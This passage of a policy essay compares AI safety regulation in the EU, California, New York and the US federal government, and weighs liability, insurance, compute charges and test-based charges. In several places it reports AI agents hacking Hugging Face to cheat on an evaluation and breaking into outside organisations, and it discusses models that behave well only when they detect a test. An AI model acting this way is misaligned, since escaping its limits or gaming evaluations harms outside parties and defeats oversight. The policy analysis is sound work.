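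The European Commission lists 21 full signatories to its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are still missing.

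Mistral signed the code even though it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. The code asks developers of the most advanced models to write a framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office, but does not always require them to publish it. Regulators may therefore know more about some companies than the public does.

### Inspections, withdrawals and fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and then evaluate a model itself. An implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also allows independent experts to evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. This avoids the main weakness of the accord's audits, because the company being inspected does not choose the inspector.

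Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to reduce the risk from a model if an evaluation raises serious concern. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may instead offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This would make a voluntary promise enforceable, much as Magnusson and Reeve proposed for food makers that kept missing their salt targets.

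The last step is a fine, which the European Commission's *Article 101* caps at 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company a chance to respond and find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model, ignoring a request to withdraw it or supplying misleading information.

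The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A small team could still watch every company that builds models this advanced, because there are few of them, but each can afford far more lawyers and engineers than the unit has staff.

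The Act's first test concerns the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

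As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents. But Article 55 explicitly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk. The exemption would also be harder to claim for any model that was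 already on sale when the company tested it. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover much of what companies do before a release.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does when a model reaches a threshold, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

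The developer must also follow its framework. It must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they create an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false statements about whether it is complying. The law protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

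The law therefore requires a company to keep a promise it could otherwise quietly ignore. The company can still change the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not stop a developer from including a clause like OpenAI's on rivals.

A vague framework is also hard to enforce. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework appeared to require. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined advanced cyber abilities with high autonomy, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules can gain from such ambiguity. It also has a reason to promise less, since the state can punish it only for breaking its promises.

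New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban before she signed the law that December. In Glachant's model of lobbying, firms can make a law less likely to pass, but New York's law passed in a weaker form.

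A December 2025 presidential order sought to override state AI laws that the administration considered restrictive, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. An order alone cannot repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

### How large are the fines?

A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, roughly the average for OpenAI and Anthropic at their mid-2026 rate of sales, earns about $95,000 a minute. The table shows how long this developer, and one that only just reaches California's revenue threshold, would take to earn back each maximum fine.

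| Law | Maximum fine | At $50 billion a year | At $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes | 18 hours |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | 53 hours |
| EU | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 11 days | At least 11 days |

Suppose the larger developer could gain $200 million by skipping some tests and releasing a model a month early. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught, since California would have to prove 200 separate violations to cancel the gain. The European maximum is $1.5 billion, so the developer would do better to wait if the chance of being fined that much were above 13 percent. But if it expected a fine of only a tenth of the maximum, $150 million, it would release early even if it were sure to pay.

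Rapid growth also weakens the European fine. If a company's revenue rose from $12.5 billion last year to $50 billion this year, a fine of 3 percent of last year's revenue would be $375 million, or less than 1 percent of this year's revenue.

Losing customers could cost the developer more than the fine. If a fifth of its revenue came from Europe, withdrawing all its models there for two months would cost about $1.7 billion. The Commission is unlikely to order a withdrawal over a missing document, and European businesses that rely on the models would object. Still, a credible threat of withdrawal could deter a developer that treats fines as a cost of doing business.

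The state laws are useful beyond their fines because they create evidence, such as an incident report or a false statement, that can help customers, investors or injured people sue. Anthropic now sells shares to the public, so shareholders could also sue if it misled them about its safety. These lawsuits depend on someone finding the problem, and neither state sends inspectors into the companies.

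### Federal testing under unpublished rules

The US government has more access to new models than either state, but no general power to block them. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before sharing it with trusted partners, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* by the law firm Fenwick. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. A classified benchmark determines which models are covered, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

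The administration finalised the testing framework in August. In September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished, and a month later Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Some secrecy makes sense, because developers could train for a published test of hacking ability and criminals could learn from it. But the government could publish the procedure and keep the test questions secret. Tech Policy Press suggests combining classified tests with a public measure of computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

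Companies have reasons to take part. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, expected them to join "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later", which is the bargain in Segerson and Miceli's model. The government is also an important customer. In June it had shown that it could act without a licensing law by applying export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, therefore calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

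That makes the federal backstop potentially stronger than California's, since losing a flagship model costs far more than $1 million. But it has a serious flaw as a way of enforcing a pledge, because an AI developer has no published rules to follow to avoid another withdrawal order, whereas British drinks makers knew exactly how to avoid the levy. The developer might respond by making its models safer, or by staying on good terms with the White House.

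The independence of the government's testers matters for the same reason. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models. In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press report, said that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House has promised not to limit AI development, so an evaluator who finds a serious danger may be giving it unwelcome news, though the request does not show that anyone altered a result. Britain's salt programme faced a similar problem after it moved from the Food Standards Agency to a minister's own department.

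*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" in August. The most ambitious proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for the most advanced systems. The narrower AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents reported to it. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

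The developers want very different laws. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five companies. Anthropic wants a new agency that can block a release if a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Microsoft proposed licences for powerful models in 2023. OpenAI wants a stronger federal testing centre but does not say whether the centre should be able to block a release. Google wants developers to certify their own models to a body that the industry funds and the government supervises. Meta rejects any review before release. If Congress acts only on what all five accept, it will not give anyone the power to block a release.

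### What could play the part of the levy?

All these laws penalize companies for breaking a rule, whereas Britain's levy taxed soft drinks that were high in sugar. A similar tax on AI would need a measure of risk to use in place of grams of sugar.

| Policy | What it measures | An obvious way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm that has already happened | Put risky work in a subsidiary with little money |
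| Compulsory insurance | An insurer's estimate of future harm | Withhold information or find a lenient insurer |
| A charge or limit on computing power | Calculations used in training | Build a dangerous model with less training |
| A charge on test results | Failures in a set of tests | Train the model to pass those tests |

**Liability** does not require an agreed unit of risk, because courts can set damages after harm occurs. If developers always paid for the damage they caused, they would have a reason to prevent it even where no regulator had foreseen the danger. Liability works badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and courts may no longer function after a large enough disaster.

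The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers be liable for certain harms even if they had been careful. If an accident showed that a much worse one could have happened, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the greater risk.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs $100 million, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 million for the accident and $100 million for the catastrophe. Ordinary liability makes the developer take account of the accident but little of the catastrophe, because it could never pay $10 trillion in damages. To make up the difference, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages each time the smaller accident occurred, because 1 percent of $10 billion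 is $100 million.

The Hugging Face hack is the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but suggested that escaped agents could do much more. But the calculation depends on a probability that no jury can observe. The $10 billion is also 100 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A developer might also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger, so the extra damages should apply only to accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe.

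An EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by it does not have to show that its maker was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the injury, and they can receive only compensation. The directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

Compulsory insurance would turn a rare future payment into a regular bill. Suppose an insurer thinks that one developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss and a less careful rival has a 0.5 percent chance. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the developers would pay annual premiums of $10 million and $50 million. The $40 million difference works like a levy on carelessness. But it is less than 0.1 percent of a developer's revenue if that revenue is $50 billion a year,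 so only much larger cover, or much larger differences in risk, would affect a decision about a flagship model.

Insurers price car insurance using data from millions of accidents, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers including WR Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. American nuclear operators must carry about $500 million of insurance per site and contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion after a serious accident, but federal law limits their liability to those amounts. A similar cap for AI would make insurance possible to sell, but the public would bear the worst losses, which are the ones the insurance is supposed to prevent.

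**Computing power** is the easiest of the four to measure. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per weight for each unit of training text. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion units of text therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations (FLOP), which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. Data centres are large and the companies that run them keep records, so an inspector could check a developer's figures.

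Under a charge on computing power, a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one with equally large models. Like a tax on each litre of soft drink regardless of its sugar, the charge would let a company save money by making less, but not by making a better product. It makes more sense if the aim is to slow the whole industry, as the common rule does in Gan's model.

Developers could also avoid the threshold by copying a larger model's abilities into a smaller one, or by having the model do more of its computing when it answers. Any fixed threshold also soon becomes outdated. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take only about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027. A mandatory limit on training would have the same problem, so an agency would have to keep lowering it.

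**Test results** are the closest counterpart to grams of sugar, because a developer can improve them by changing the model. A government could charge developers for each percentage point of test cases in which a model helped with a planned attack or exceeded its instructions. The more closely the tests matched the real danger, the more the charge would reward safety work.

It would also reward cheating. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during the test. An AI model might learn to behave well when it detects a test, even if no one at the company intends it. Stan reports that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face did so to cheat on an evaluation.

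A developer can distort a test's result by repeating the test and reporting only the best score. Suppose the law exempts models that fail no more than 10 out of 1,000 test requests, and a model's true failure rate is 1.5 percent. The model would pass about 12 percent of the time by luck. If the developer could run five such tests and report only the best, the chance of passing would rise to nearly half. An independent tester who drew new questions and reported every result could prevent this. A deeper problem would remain, because nobody knows how far success in any test reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

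No single policy here does for AI what the levy did for drinks. Liability for accidents and a duty to insure look most practical for harms that insurers and courts can already price. A charge based on test results might suit a narrow danger with good tests, such as a model's tendency to help with hacking, but it seems premature for loss of control.

### The case against binding rules now

Opponents of new laws argue that AI changes too fast for legislation to keep up. The European Commission, for example, is already reviewing the threshold that the AI Act set in 2024. A detailed limit based on today's tests might force developers to spend money on the wrong precautions for years. Limits on salt don't have this problem, because a gram of sodium will mean the same thing in 2030 as it does now.

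They also argue that delay helps competitors abroad. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". He proposes that companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, so officials can prepare without delaying the release. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly points out that a national law on testing before release would not reach every developer whose model could do harm. Other models may soon match the hacking abilities of the leading American ones, and researchers have already reproduced some of those abilities with models that anyone can download.

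Penalties can also reduce what regulators learn. A developer that faces a large fine whenever it reports a failure has a reason to look less hard for failures. This is a good argument for punishing concealment more heavily than honest mistakes, which the EU could do within its existing limits. It is a weaker argument for having no penalty, since companies that face no penalty can also stay silent.

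Many people in the industry disagree with waiting. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) describes a July letter in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help "buy time to address emerging risks". The signatories are self-selected, but they know the work and could lose money if development slowed.

The objections are strongest against fixed technical limits and charges, which need a measure of risk that does not yet exist. They are much weaker against laws that require companies to report accidents, admit inspectors and keep their published promises. Those duties can stay the same while the tests change, and a fine that grows with revenue would make breaking them more expensive than it is in California now.
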